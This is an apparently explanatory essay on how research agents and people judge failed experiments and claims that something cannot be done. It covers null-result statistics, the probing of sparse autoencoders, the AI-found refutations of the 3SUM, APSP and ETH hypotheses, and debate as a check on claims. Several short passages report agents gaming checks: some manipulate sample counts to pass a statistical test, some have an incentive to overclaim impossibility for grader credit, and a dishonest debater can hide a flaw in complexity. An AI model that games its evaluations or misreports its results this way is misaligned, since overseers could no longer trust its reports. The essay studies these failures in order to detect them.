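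An agent can also put effort into diagnosing a failure even when the diagnosis couldn't change what it does next. The operators of Station, the discovery environment whose agents write their own pivot policies, list "negative certification" among the tasks that waste their agents' effort. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* describes this as trying to prove formally that a method is futile when most people already suspect it. An agent doing this has given up on the method but is still using its budget on it.

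Diagnosis can't be the whole explanation, however. Codex and MLEvolve both used gpt-5.4-mini, but Codex's pivot rate was 9% and MLEvolve's was 58%. Even allowing for the small number of runs, a difference that large suggests that the software around the model strongly affects how often it changes direction. MLEvolve is built to produce many variants, while Codex keeps editing what it has.

Memory of earlier failures can also affect what an agent tries next. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designed neural networks. After its first bold experiment failed, it made only cautious changes, and its developers concluded that it would never have stopped doing so without outside prompting. This account covers only one agent. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven leading models on 36 long tasks and found that reusing experience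 sometimes helped the agents and sometimes misled them. It also found that agents with similar final scores could have quite different weaknesses.

Agents sometimes stop early for reasons unrelated to the merit of an idea. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports a run in which Qwen 3.7 Max wrote down a hypothesis and a way to test it, then stopped after about 65 seconds and announced that it was ready for its next instruction. It had run no experiment and had no evidence against its hypothesis. It seems to have misunderstood whose turn it was, so advice about testing ideas fairly before abandoning them wouldn't have helped.

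A supervisor who sees only that an agent stopped early can't tell what to correct. Telling every agent to persist might help one that is waiting for an instruction, but it would make things worse for one that is watching a crashed job.

### Whether newer models do better

Prime Intellect's results suggest that the best models of summer 2026 handled failed ideas much better than weaker models did. But the task made this easier, because every idea produced a number, retesting an old one took only a few more training runs, and the agents knew that a better method existed. An agent looking for a drift detector doesn't know whether a better method exists, and it must also decide what counts as a fair test.

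Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the two models that took part in both kinds of study. On the training task, each closed more than a third of the gap to the human record, ahead of most of the other models. On the drift question, both ended with negative results from tests that were too weak. So a model that does fairly well when a metric exposes its mistakes may still make poor decisions without one.

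Fable 5 and Opus 5 might do better on open questions, since they reopened old failures most productively. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test both. They couldn't include Fable 5 in August because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Both studies date from August, so neither covers models released in the autumn. The October findings in *Into the Unknown* suggest that the agents it tested still often failed to go back and fix known problems, but they don't show whether the strongest models did so less often.

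## What a failed experiment shows

An experiment can fail because the idea is false, but also because the code has a bug, noise hides a real effect, or the settings don't suit the method. Research agents and people both misread a failure when they drop an idea because their code crashed.

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no experiment tests a hypothesis on its own, which philosophers call the Duhem-Quine problem. Suppose the researcher predicts that a classifier trained on the model's internals will detect drift better than the crude check. The prediction holds only if the internals contain information about drift, the data-loading code works, the test uses enough data and the training settings are reasonable. If the classifier does worse, at least one of these assumptions is probably false, but the result doesn't show which.

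Someone determined to save the hypothesis can therefore always blame something else. But the researcher can check most of the other assumptions separately and estimate how much of the blame belongs to the hypothesis.

### How much to conclude from a null result

A null result is a test that finds no statistically significant effect. How strongly it counts against an idea depends on the test's power, which is the probability that the test would detect an effect of a given size if the effect were there. Let $p$ be the chance, before the test, that the effect is real. Let $w$ be the power and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate, the probability that the test finds an effect that isn't there. After a null result, Bayes' rule gives

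$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p(1-w)}{p(1-w)+(1-p)(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose the prior probability $p$ that an effect is real is 0.3 and the false-positive rate is 5%. After a null result, the chance that the effect is real is 18% if the experiment's power is 0.5, and 4% if the power is 0.9.

These figures assume that the code works. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a bug that hides any effect. With the bug, the test gives a null result 95% of the time even if the effect is real. Without it, the test misses a real effect 10% of the time. A real effect then produces a null result with probability $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.95$, or 0.27. This raises the chance that the effect is real after a null result from 4% to 11%.

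| Power | Chance of a bug | Chance that the effect is real after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 5% |

At this point, checking the code is more useful than collecting more data. Repeating the whole experiment with the same code also leaves an 8% chance that the effect is real, because a bug would hide it both times. If a colleague rewrote the code from scratch, with a separate 20% chance of a bug, a second null result would lower that chance to about 3%.

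The researcher can calculate the power before running the experiment. Suppose a drift detector is worth having if it is 2 percentage points more accurate than the crude check, and its lead varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 6 points. A test on 35 datasets has a 50% chance of detecting a 2-point lead, and a test on 95 has a 90% chance. But the test on 95 datasets has only a 37% chance of detecting a 1-point lead, so a claim of "90% power" means little without the effect size it refers to.

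### Evidence that an effect is absent

A small enough test will nearly always find no effect, so a null result alone isn't evidence that there is none. An equivalence test can provide stronger evidence. The researcher first states the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out an effect that large in either direction. With the usual 5% tests, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the range of effects too small to matter.

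Suppose the detector leads by 0.3 points on average over 95 datasets. The standard error is $6/\sqrt{95}$, or 0.62 points, so the interval is

$$0.3\pm1.645\times0.62,$$

which runs from −0.7 to 1.3. This lies inside the range from −2 to 2, so the researcher can conclude that the detector isn't usefully better than the crude check. If the same average lead came from 20 datasets, the interval would run from −1.9 to 2.5, and a useful lead would still be possible. A conventional test finds no significant difference in either case, but only the larger study supports dropping this classifier. The researcher has to choose the 2-point limit before seeing the results, because otherwise they could widen it until the test passed.

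A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the data under one by their probability under the other. If the hypotheses are no lead and a 2-point lead, the result from 95 datasets favours no lead by about 40 to 1, while the same average from 20 datasets favours it by only about 2 to 1.

But the answer depends heavily on the alternative. Suppose the alternative is a normal distribution of possible leads, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The result from 95 datasets then favours no lead by only 3 to 1, because many of the leads it allows would also have produced a result close to zero. A reader can't interpret a Bayes factor without knowing which alternative the researcher chose.

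### Stopping when the data look right

A conventional test has a 5% false-positive rate only if the researcher decides in advance how much data to collect. Testing after every batch and stopping at the first significant result raises the rate to 14% with five equal batches and 19% with ten, because each test is another chance to get a false positive. In its early runs, Prime Intellect saw agents manipulate the number of samples to pass its statistical test, so it fixed the number of runs and the seeds in advance.

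Early stopping can also produce false negatives, which matter more for decisions to abandon. Suppose the detector really has a 2-point lead, but the researcher checks after 10 datasets and gives up if it is behind. The detector has a 15% chance of being behind at that point, so the test's power can't exceed 85%, even if the researcher had planned to use 95 datasets. Early results are also usually not significant, so anyone who wants an excuse to quit can stop then.

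Researchers can check their results early without misleading themselves if they plan the checks in advance. With five checks, requiring significance at about the 1.6% level at each one keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Bayes factors are less affected by repeated checks than significance tests are. If there is no effect, the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches 20 to 1 in favour of an alternative chosen in advance is at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher checks.

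### A checklist for negative results

Before accepting a negative result as a reason to abandon work, a verifier, whether a person or a program, can ask for six things.

| Item | What to ask for | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control | Proof that the same test finds an effect that is definitely there, such as drift that the researcher planted | Tests that couldn't have found anything |
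| Measured noise | The spread across repeated runs and the smallest difference the test can detect | Weak tests and unlucky results |
| Implementation check | Small cases with known answers, or an independent rewrite | Bugs |
| Adequate tuning | As much effort on the method's settings as on its rival's | Good methods with bad settings |
| Stated scope | The exact methods, data and models that failed | A few failures presented as proof that no method can work |
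| Conditions for reopening | A result or event that would justify trying again | Permanent decisions based on temporary obstacles |

A positive control has to be about as difficult as the real task. If a researcher plants an enormous drift and the detector finds it, that shows the code runs, but not that the detector could find the subtle drift that matters.

Measuring noise can also make a test more sensitive. Prime Intellect gave its agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and most of the best results came from these runs. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a training run with the same seed changed the loss much less than changing the seed did. An agent could therefore detect a smaller difference between two methods by comparing them on the same seed, without using more compute.

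### Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

In 2025, the interpretability team Nanda leads at Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), after spending much of 2024 on them. An SAE is a network that rewrites another model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to one concept people could understand.

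Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped to detect harmful requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. They compared two kinds of probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. The linear probe used all of the activity, while the SAE probes used only one or a few SAE features. They trained the probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on other datasets, which included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that the probes hadn't seen. They expected the SAE probes to do better there, because a classifier that relies on a few clear concepts has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

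On the unfamiliar data, the linear probe had about a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. SAE probes that used about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They say the experiment's result wouldn't have been enough by itself to support this conclusion. They also relied on other groups' failures to make SAEs useful for probing models, steering them and removing knowledge from them. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and named some circumstances in which they might return to the work, so they paused it rather than abandoning it completely.

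### What the failure could be blamed on

The team's prediction combined three assumptions, any of which could be false: that SAE features match the model's concepts, that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few such concepts, and that classifiers using only a few concepts generalize better to unfamiliar data.

Sam Marks doubted that a classifier generalises better just because it uses fewer concepts. In an online exchange with the team, Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten the linear probe, so the experiment didn't test whether SAEs find the right concepts. Marks also thought that when an ordinary classifier wins, researchers should lower their expectations of interpretability in general, not only of SAEs. The team replied that detecting harmful intent is important in its own right. They would have accepted a slightly worse result from the SAEs, but took the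 large gap as a sign that the SAEs had missed the right concepts.

Smith and colleagues had one piece of evidence that the SAEs were partly to blame. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity, so the probe was not limited to a few features. It scored only about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activity when tested on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. The SAE was therefore discarding information that the probe needed to generalise.

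Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used artificial data whose true dictionary they knew. A classical method given that dictionary identified the active concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations, but the same method failed when given a dictionary that an SAE had learned. The original test had no positive control like the true dictionary. The results suggest that the problem is how SAEs learn their dictionaries. The paper doesn't offer a full solution, because the classical way of learning a dictionary also failed when there were many concepts.

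### How the SAE test does on the checklist

The linear probe's success was a partial positive control, because it showed that the labels made sense and that the model's activity contained the information. But its score was near-perfect, so the SAE probes could at best have tied it. The team had said in advance, though, that it would be encouraged if they came close.

Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, so they retrained some from scratch and fine-tuned others. They also tried two ways of choosing features. But other SAE settings can cause problems too. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an SAE limited to too few features at once learns features that mix several concepts. In a simulation with known features, an SAE with such a limit reconstructed the data better than one that contained the true features, with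 an error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too strict a limit. Smith and colleagues compared several limits, so an overly strict one probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that SAE probes had little advantage over ordinary ones, this time on 113 datasets. This makes a bug in one team's code a less likely explanation, though Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies. The online discussion *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* includes the objection that using the same layer of the model for every task is unfair. An SAE probe that can use only a few features may suffer more from a badly chosen layer than an ordinary probe does.

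Noise was a problem across the field. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that their setup might be too noisy to distinguish the different ways of training SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later ran each standard benchmark five times on the same SAE. On one benchmark, where the average score was 0.094, two single scores had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Only 7 of 34 metrics could reliably distinguish four similar SAEs. Researchers may therefore have discarded real improvements to SAEs because their benchmarks couldn't detect them. The benchmark based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets was the most reliable, which makes their negative result more convincing.

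The team was fairly careful about the scope of its conclusion. *Position* (2025) argues that the negative results concern tasks in which researchers already know which concept they want, and that SAEs remain powerful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. The team largely agreed, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defended the decision while calling SAEs a powerful tool for discovery. As an exception, it cited a study in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though not on English-only data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reached a similar view. It recommends starting with an ordinary probe when the target is known, and considers SAEs more attractive when researchers want a set of features to reuse for many questions.

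### Whether the decision was reasonable

The team had better evidence for putting less effort into SAEs than for any particular explanation of why they failed. It only needed to show that its time was probably better used elsewhere, not that SAEs could never work. Several disappointing results on different tasks supported that judgment, and the team had other projects it wanted to pursue, including studies of models that reason at length before answering.

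People still disagree about whether the team's wider move away from reverse-engineering networks came too early or too late. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one person worries that demanding results within ten years discourages the curiosity behind major discoveries, while another says the disappointing outcome could have been foreseen years earlier.

The weakest part of the decision was its conditions for reopening. The team said it might return if it found an important and tractable direction, or if there was significant progress on SAEs' main problems, but it didn't say how much progress would be enough. It could have said, for example, that it would return once an SAE probe came within 0.01 of the linear probe on the same unfamiliar data.

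A precise condition for resuming the work would make later results easier to interpret. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a new kind of SAE beat earlier ones on standard benchmarks but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets. Without such a condition, people could cite these results either for or against resuming the work.

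## Checking the claim that something cannot be done

Four failed attempts to build a drift detector can be a good reason to stop working on one, but they don't show that it is impossible. An infeasibility claim is the claim that no method, or no method of a stated kind, can reach the goal. Such claims are much harder to support than claims that something can be done. One working detector, which anyone could test, would prove that detectors are possible, but proving that they are impossible takes an argument that covers every method, including those nobody has thought of.

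Sometimes it is easy to prove that a method cannot work. Suppose a model ignores one column of its input data, and only that column drifts. The model's internal activity stays exactly the same, so no method that reads only the internals can detect the drift. A crude check that compares the input data directly can still detect it, so the proof is valid only for methods that read nothing but the internals.

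### Five kinds of support

The table lists the support that an infeasibility claim can have, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Support | What it rules out | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| A checked proof | Every method that the formal statement covers | Each step, by machine, and whether the formal statement matches the claim in words |
| Exhaustive search of a finite space | Every option in that space | Whether the list is complete and the test of each option is reliable |
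| A proof that one class of methods fails | Every method in the class | The proof, and whether promising methods lie outside the class |
| A result that depends on an unproved hypothesis | Every method, if the hypothesis is true | The derivation, but only the evidence for the hypothesis |
| Many failed attempts | At most the methods people tried | How varied the attempts were and how well people tested them |

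The order is rough because the scope of the claim matters too. A researcher who tests ten statistics on each of a model's 32 layers has made an exhaustive search of 320 options. If the tests are reliable, the search rules out all of them, but it is weak evidence about detectors in general.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

Computer scientists have relied heavily on results that depend on unproved hypotheses. Two of the most important hypotheses concerned 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps for $n$ numbers. APSP is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about $n^3$ steps for $n$ points.

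Decades of work had produced only slight speedups for 3SUM and APSP, never lowering their respective exponents of 2 and 3. Many researchers therefore believed that no method could solve 3SUM in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps, or APSP in $n^{3-\varepsilon}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero.

These hypotheses affected other problems through reductions. A reduction converts one problem into another, so that a fast method for the second also gives a fast method for the first. For instance, 3SUM can be reduced to the problem of deciding whether any three of $n$ points in a plane lie on a line. The reduction turns each number $a$ in a 3SUM list into the point $(a, a^3)$. Three different points on this curve lie on a line exactly when their values of $a$ add up to zero. For example, −5, 2 and 3 add up to zero, and the points (−5, −125), (2, 8) and (3, 27) lie on a line with slope 19. A much faster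 way of finding three points on a line would therefore also solve 3SUM much faster.

Someone who had spent months on the geometry problem could stop after concluding that a faster algorithm for it would also give a faster algorithm for 3SUM, which experts had failed to find for decades. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) describes how such reductions gave researchers a reason why so many algorithms hadn't improved and identified the obstacle they would have to overcome.

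But the evidence for the hypotheses themselves was mostly that people had tried and failed to disprove them. Bill Gasarch set out the reasons for believing them in a draft from about 2024, which appears in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had tried to find a faster method for 3SUM, and Gasarch thought they couldn't. He regretted that 3SUM had no equivalent of the Cook-Levin theorem, which shows that a fast method for the logic problem SAT would give fast methods for a large class of other problems.

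Reductions made the record of failure more impressive, because anyone who failed on a problem equivalent to 3SUM had also failed on 3SUM. However, many failed attempts are much weaker evidence that something cannot be done if most of them used similar techniques.

### How the hypotheses fell

In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses. Their algorithms solve 3SUM in about $n^{1.9992}$ steps and APSP in about $n^{2.9995}$. Anthropic's model Claude had discovered the central algorithm, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to verify and improve cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster algorithm for that problem, with no human input during the session.

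Known reductions turn both 3SUM and APSP into the task of multiplying an $N \times D$ matrix by a $D \times N$ matrix, where $D$ is much smaller than $N$. Only about $N^2/\sqrt{D}$ of the $N^2$ entries in the product are needed. Computing those entries one at a time takes about $N^2\sqrt{D}$ steps, and computing the whole product takes about $N^2$. The new algorithm takes about $N^2/D^{0.063}$. It adapts a 1982 method by Don Coppersmith that repeatedly splits the multiplication into smaller ones, and it skips the ones that don't contribute to any needed entry. This saves work because the needed entries share most of the smaller multiplications.

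Nine days later, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave a simpler version with weaker exponents. Other researchers can check and rework an algorithm that quickly because it specifies every step. Most failed attempts leave no record, so nobody could have checked the decades of earlier failures in the same way.

Researchers had also proved that certain classes of methods couldn't beat the old exponents. For example, a method for APSP that may only add lengths and pick the smaller of two takes about $n^3$ operations. Those proofs are still correct, but they don't cover the new algorithm, which converts the problem into one about a network without lengths and counts triangles there by ordinary matrix multiplication. There had been a hint that such classes were too narrow, since a method for 3SUM needs about $n^2$ comparisons if it may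 compare only three of the numbers at a time, but only about $n\log^2 n$ if it may compare six.

Researchers had tried to base their results on safer assumptions. *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses* (Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2022) relied partly on the assumed hardness of versions of 3SUM and APSP in which the inputs can be any real numbers. Those assumptions have now been refuted too, using a reduction that the same three researchers had designed as evidence of hardness.

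After other researchers published some related conjectures in 2019, Vassilevska Williams thought of a way to refute them, but it failed with the first matrix identities tried. A doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, tried a few more, and nobody worked on the notes after March 2023. Claude later succeeded with essentially the same approach and an identity from Coppersmith's 1982 paper. The earlier failures had ruled out only particular identities, and a list of those still to try would have made it easier to see that the approach could still work.

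### What the refutation changes

For a list of a million numbers, $n^{1.9992}$ is about 1% less than $n^2$. It falls to half of $n^2$ only when the list has more than $10^{376}$ numbers. The new algorithms also have enormous constant factors, which these figures leave out. So far, a programmer who relied on the 3SUM hypothesis in deciding not to wait for a much faster program has lost nothing.

The hypothesis ruled out even the smallest reduction in the exponent, whereas the programmer only needed to know that a large reduction was unlikely soon. A small improvement refutes the hypothesis but barely affects the programmer's assumption. Theorists who stayed away from 3SUM, by contrast, missed a major discovery. Their choice wasn't necessarily unreasonable, but they should have considered that equivalence to 3SUM both lowered the chance of success on any one problem and raised the value of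 success, because a single new algorithm would speed up all the equivalent problems.

If a hardness hypothesis is refuted, the effect on each problem depends on the direction of the reductions. Comparing two tree-shaped structures, such as RNA molecules, is equivalent to APSP, so a faster APSP algorithm would immediately give a faster way to compare them. A faster 3SUM algorithm would not do the same for finding three points on a line, because nobody knows how to turn that problem into 3SUM. The problem might still be hard, but the main evidence for its difficulty would be gone, so someone who dropped it because of the 3SUM hypothesis would have a reason to reconsider. Conditional results are useful in this way because they come with a clear condition for reopening the work.

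Gasarch suggests falling back on weaker conjectures, such as that nobody can solve 3SUM in fewer than about $n^{1.5}$ steps, though he jokes that an AI will then manage it in $n^{1.499999}$. Alman and Vassilevska Williams are sure their exponents can be improved. They suggest basing new hypotheses on a version of the triangle problem that their technique doesn't speed up, or on "combinatorial" algorithms, which avoid this kind of algebra. Years of work on older techniques haven't refuted the triangle hypothesis, but there has been very little work on the new one.

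Their paper also explained why problems such as SAT might require different techniques. Within about three weeks, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic form of SAT, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents one of the algorithms that refuted it.

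Both companies checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but somebody still has to check that this statement matches the paper's claim. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that AI models compared Anthropic's formal statement with its paper. The hypothesis is false either way, but the comparison could matter more for an impossibility proof. If the formal definition of a "method" leaves out something that researchers can do, a valid proof won't support the claim as worded in the paper.

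### CARTOGRAPH and its library of models

A more modest claim is that none of the explanations on a list fits the data. Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, describe CARTOGRAPH, a system that can reach this conclusion automatically. It has a library of candidate models, chooses experiments to distinguish between them, and names the best one when the evidence is strong enough. It also measures how badly even the best model fits:

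$$\rho=\frac{\min_{\ell}\lVert y-f_\ell\rVert}{\lVert\phi(y)\rVert}.$$

Here $y$ is the observed data and $f_\ell$ is what model $\ell$ predicts after CARTOGRAPH fits it to that data. The term $\phi(y)$ contains summary features, such as a drug's peak concentration, and sets the scale. If the residual $\rho$ exceeds a threshold, CARTOGRAPH withdraws any model it has named and flags the library as inadequate. Shah and Kartik set the threshold so that about 95% of cases that belong in the library would pass.

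CARTOGRAPH was tested on a library of three models of how the body handles a drug taken by mouth, using three drug mechanisms that none of the models could represent. Each time, it named a model in the early rounds and withdrew it as more data came in. The residuals ended between 0.26 and 0.34, above the 0.25 threshold for rejecting a model, while a control case that the library could represent ended at 0.13. A simpler check, based on how uncertain the best model's predictions were, missed all three because a wrong model can still make confident predictions. But CARTOGRAPH's margin was small: with a threshold of 0.30 it would have accepted one wrong model, and with 0.35 all three.

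Shah and Kartik also audited 40 claims from A-Lab, an automated laboratory that had reported making new materials. A later manual analysis confirmed 36 of the claims and found 4 inconclusive. For each claim, the audit calculated

$$\rho=\sqrt{\left(\frac{R}{20}\right)^2+\left(\frac{100-w_t}{100}\right)^2+\left(\frac{w_a}{100}\right)^2},$$

where $R$ measures the mismatch between the sample's diffraction pattern and the fitted one, $w_t$ is the percentage of the sample that was the target material, and $w_a$ is the percentage made up by the largest other component. With a threshold of 0.776, the audit flagged all 4 inconclusive claims and passed 32 of the 36 confirmed ones.

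Half of the eight flags were false alarms. The test did flag all four inconclusive claims, but four are too few to establish how reliable it is, since a test that catches only half of such claims would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Shah and Kartik also set the threshold using confirmed claims from the same audit, so most of those claims were bound to pass. Resampling the claims gave thresholds from about 0.50 to 1.09. A sample with $R=10$ that is 40% target and 50% something else has a residual of 0.93, so some thresholds in that range would flag it and others would not. A simpler test based only on the missing target material gave the same counts.

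A high residual shows only that no model in the library fits, which is much narrower than proving infeasibility. A researcher can respond by adding another model, and CARTOGRAPH keeps running experiments after it flags the library. The A-Lab audit examined claims of success rather than of impossibility.

Shah and Kartik also tried the three models on real measurements from a database of environmental chemicals. They skipped 88 of 96 datasets because at least one model couldn't be fitted, and they take this as a sign that the library is inadequate for many chemicals. But when one model can't be fitted to a dataset, either of the other two still might be.

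### Why an agent may claim too much

An agent that stops work on a problem may get credit for a discovery if it reports that the problem can't be solved, but it fails the task if it reports only that it couldn't solve it. Suppose a correct solution and an accepted impossibility claim earn the same credit. An agent with a 10% chance of solving the problem then does better on average by declaring it impossible whenever graders would wrongly accept more than 10% of such claims. Training on those grades could encourage overclaiming even if the agent never intends to deceive. The agent that wrote a paper arguing that no drift detector could exist had a similar incentive, though it may just have misread its evidence.

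When a verifier can't check the claim directly, they can test the agent making it. One way is to include problems with known solutions among the agent's tasks and hide the solutions. If the agent claims that one of these problems is impossible, it must be wrong. The tasks should also include some provably impossible problems, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by never calling anything impossible.

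Planted problems also help a verifier judge how strongly an agent's failure suggests that a problem can't be solved. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* gave agents the research questions of three published papers but hid the findings. Agents in Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, while OpenAI's Codex recovered 15.4%. Suppose these rates were the agents' chances of solving a solvable problem, and a new problem had a 50% chance of being solvable. That chance would fall to 27% if a Station agent failed, but only to 46% if Codex failed. These figures assume that the planted problems are as hard as the real one, which is difficult to ensure when people have already solved the planted ones. Station's rate also varied between the three papers, from 42% to 76%.

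### Fresh attempts and debate

A verifier can also give the problem to new agents that haven't seen the failed work, so that earlier mistakes don't influence them. But the failed work may contain the idea they need. After seeing Claude's proof, Vassilevska Williams gave Akmal's old notes, Coppersmith's paper and the conjectures from 2019 to two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both refuted the conjectures in under half an hour. After a second prompt, both found an algorithm that was enough to refute the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. When she asked them to draw that conclusion, they did, but doubted it because it seemed too surprising.

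Without Akmal's notes, each model failed to refute the 2019 conjectures in all three of its attempts. In one attempt, Fable 5.1 concluded that that route probably would not lead to a refutation. A verifier who used only agents without the notes would have seen six failures out of six, even though the problem was solvable. A better check would give the earlier work to some agents and withhold it from others. However, Vassilevska Williams ran each model only once with the notes, and the prompts pointed to the right 1982 paper, which is much easier to choose in hindsight.

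Another option is the form of debate that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who may know less than either of them. This could work well for impossibility claims because the challenger needs to show only one working method, or one false step in the argument, and the judge only has to check that. For example, an agent that claimed no drift detector could exist would lose if its opponent produced one.

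An impossibility argument is hard to check when it has a flaw that the challenger can't find. Beth Barnes and Christiano called a version of this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Suppose the argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check only one. A challenger who knows which step is false will win, but one who only suspects a mistake has to guess and will be right 1% of the time. A longer argument lowers the odds further, so a dishonest debater benefits from complexity.

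Before 2026, someone challenging the 3SUM hypothesis could not have shown the judge a faster algorithm, because the one that existed had not been found. When a challenger fails to refute a claim that something is impossible, the judge should therefore count this as one more failed attempt, and weight it by how often that challenger finds flaws the judge has planted.

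## Judging decisions when abandoned work has no outcome

A verifier can show that the argument for dropping a line of research was weak, but the line might have failed anyway. Measuring how often a laboratory or an agent gives up too soon requires comparing its decisions with outcomes, and abandoned lines have none. Courts, banks and hospitals face the same difficulty, and statisticians have worked out how much one can infer from the remaining data.

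### From bail to research

A judge who decides on bail has to predict whether a defendant, if released, will return to court without committing another offence. That prediction can be checked only if the judge grants bail. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, a paper on how to compare human decisions with a computer model's predictions. The comparison is even harder because judges may have based their decisions on information that nobody recorded.

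| Element | Bail | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A defendant | A line of research at a decision point |
| Decision that reveals the outcome | Release | Continue |
| Outcome | Whether the defendant returns without reoffending | Whether the line succeeds |
| Recorded information | Charges, past convictions | Logs, results so far |
| Unrecorded information | How the defendant behaved in court | A hunch, a conversation with a colleague |

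Statisticians state the problem using potential outcomes, which are the results a case would have under each possible decision. Let $Y_i(1)$ be the result of line $i$ if someone continues it, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let $Y_i(0)$ be the result if they stop, which for now is always 0. Let $D_i$ be 1 if they actually continued and 0 if they stopped. We see $Y_i(1)$ only when $D_i=1$. If the laboratory had continued every line, its success rate would have been

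$$P(D{=}1)\,P(Y(1){=}1\mid D{=}1)+P(D{=}0)\,P(Y(1){=}1\mid D{=}0).$$

The records supply everything here except the last term, the chance that a stopped line would have succeeded.

### What 100 lines can show

Suppose a laboratory considered 100 lines of research and continued 40, of which 16 succeeded. Its records would show a 40% success rate whether the managers chose well or badly. If they chose well, perhaps only 6 of the 60 stopped lines would have succeeded, making the rate for all 100 lines 22%. If they chose badly, perhaps 30 would have succeeded, making it 46%.

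If we assume nothing about the stopped lines, they could have produced from 0 to 60 successes, so the success rate for all 100 lines lies between 16% and 76%. These limits are called worst-case bounds. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) traces the approach to work by the economist Charles Manski in 1989. The range is 60 percentage points wide because the laboratory stopped 60% of its lines. It would be just as wide for a laboratory that had stopped 6,000 lines out of 10,000.

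A rule that would have continued the same 40 lines and 20 more would have had between 16 and 36 successes in 60 lines, a rate of 27% to 60%. This range is narrower, but it is based only on the outcomes of the 40 lines that the managers also continued. The choice between the rule and the managers depends entirely on the other 20, whose success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this difficulty at a company that made small loans. Repayment data showed whether a model was right to reject loans that the loan officers had approved, but there were no data for loans that the officers had refused and the model would have approved. Similarly, the laboratory can count how many successes it would have had if it had continued only 25 of its 40 lines, but not how many it would have had if it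 had continued 60. Its records can therefore support quitting sooner but not being more patient.

If the laboratory can afford to finish a few stopped lines, it should pick them from those 20, because the other 40 can't affect the comparison. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on the risk of very bad outcomes, ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty finding each one would remove, relative to the cost of finding it.

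Missing outcomes can also mislead a laboratory about its own criteria. Suppose that strong early results raise a line's chance of success from 10% to 40%, while a famous collaborator makes no difference. The laboratory has 200 lines, 50 with each combination, and continues every line that has strong results, a famous collaborator, or both. Among the continued lines, those with a famous collaborator succeed 25% of the time and those without succeed 40% of the time. Famous collaborators appear to do harm because all the continued lines without one had strong early results, while only half of those with one did.

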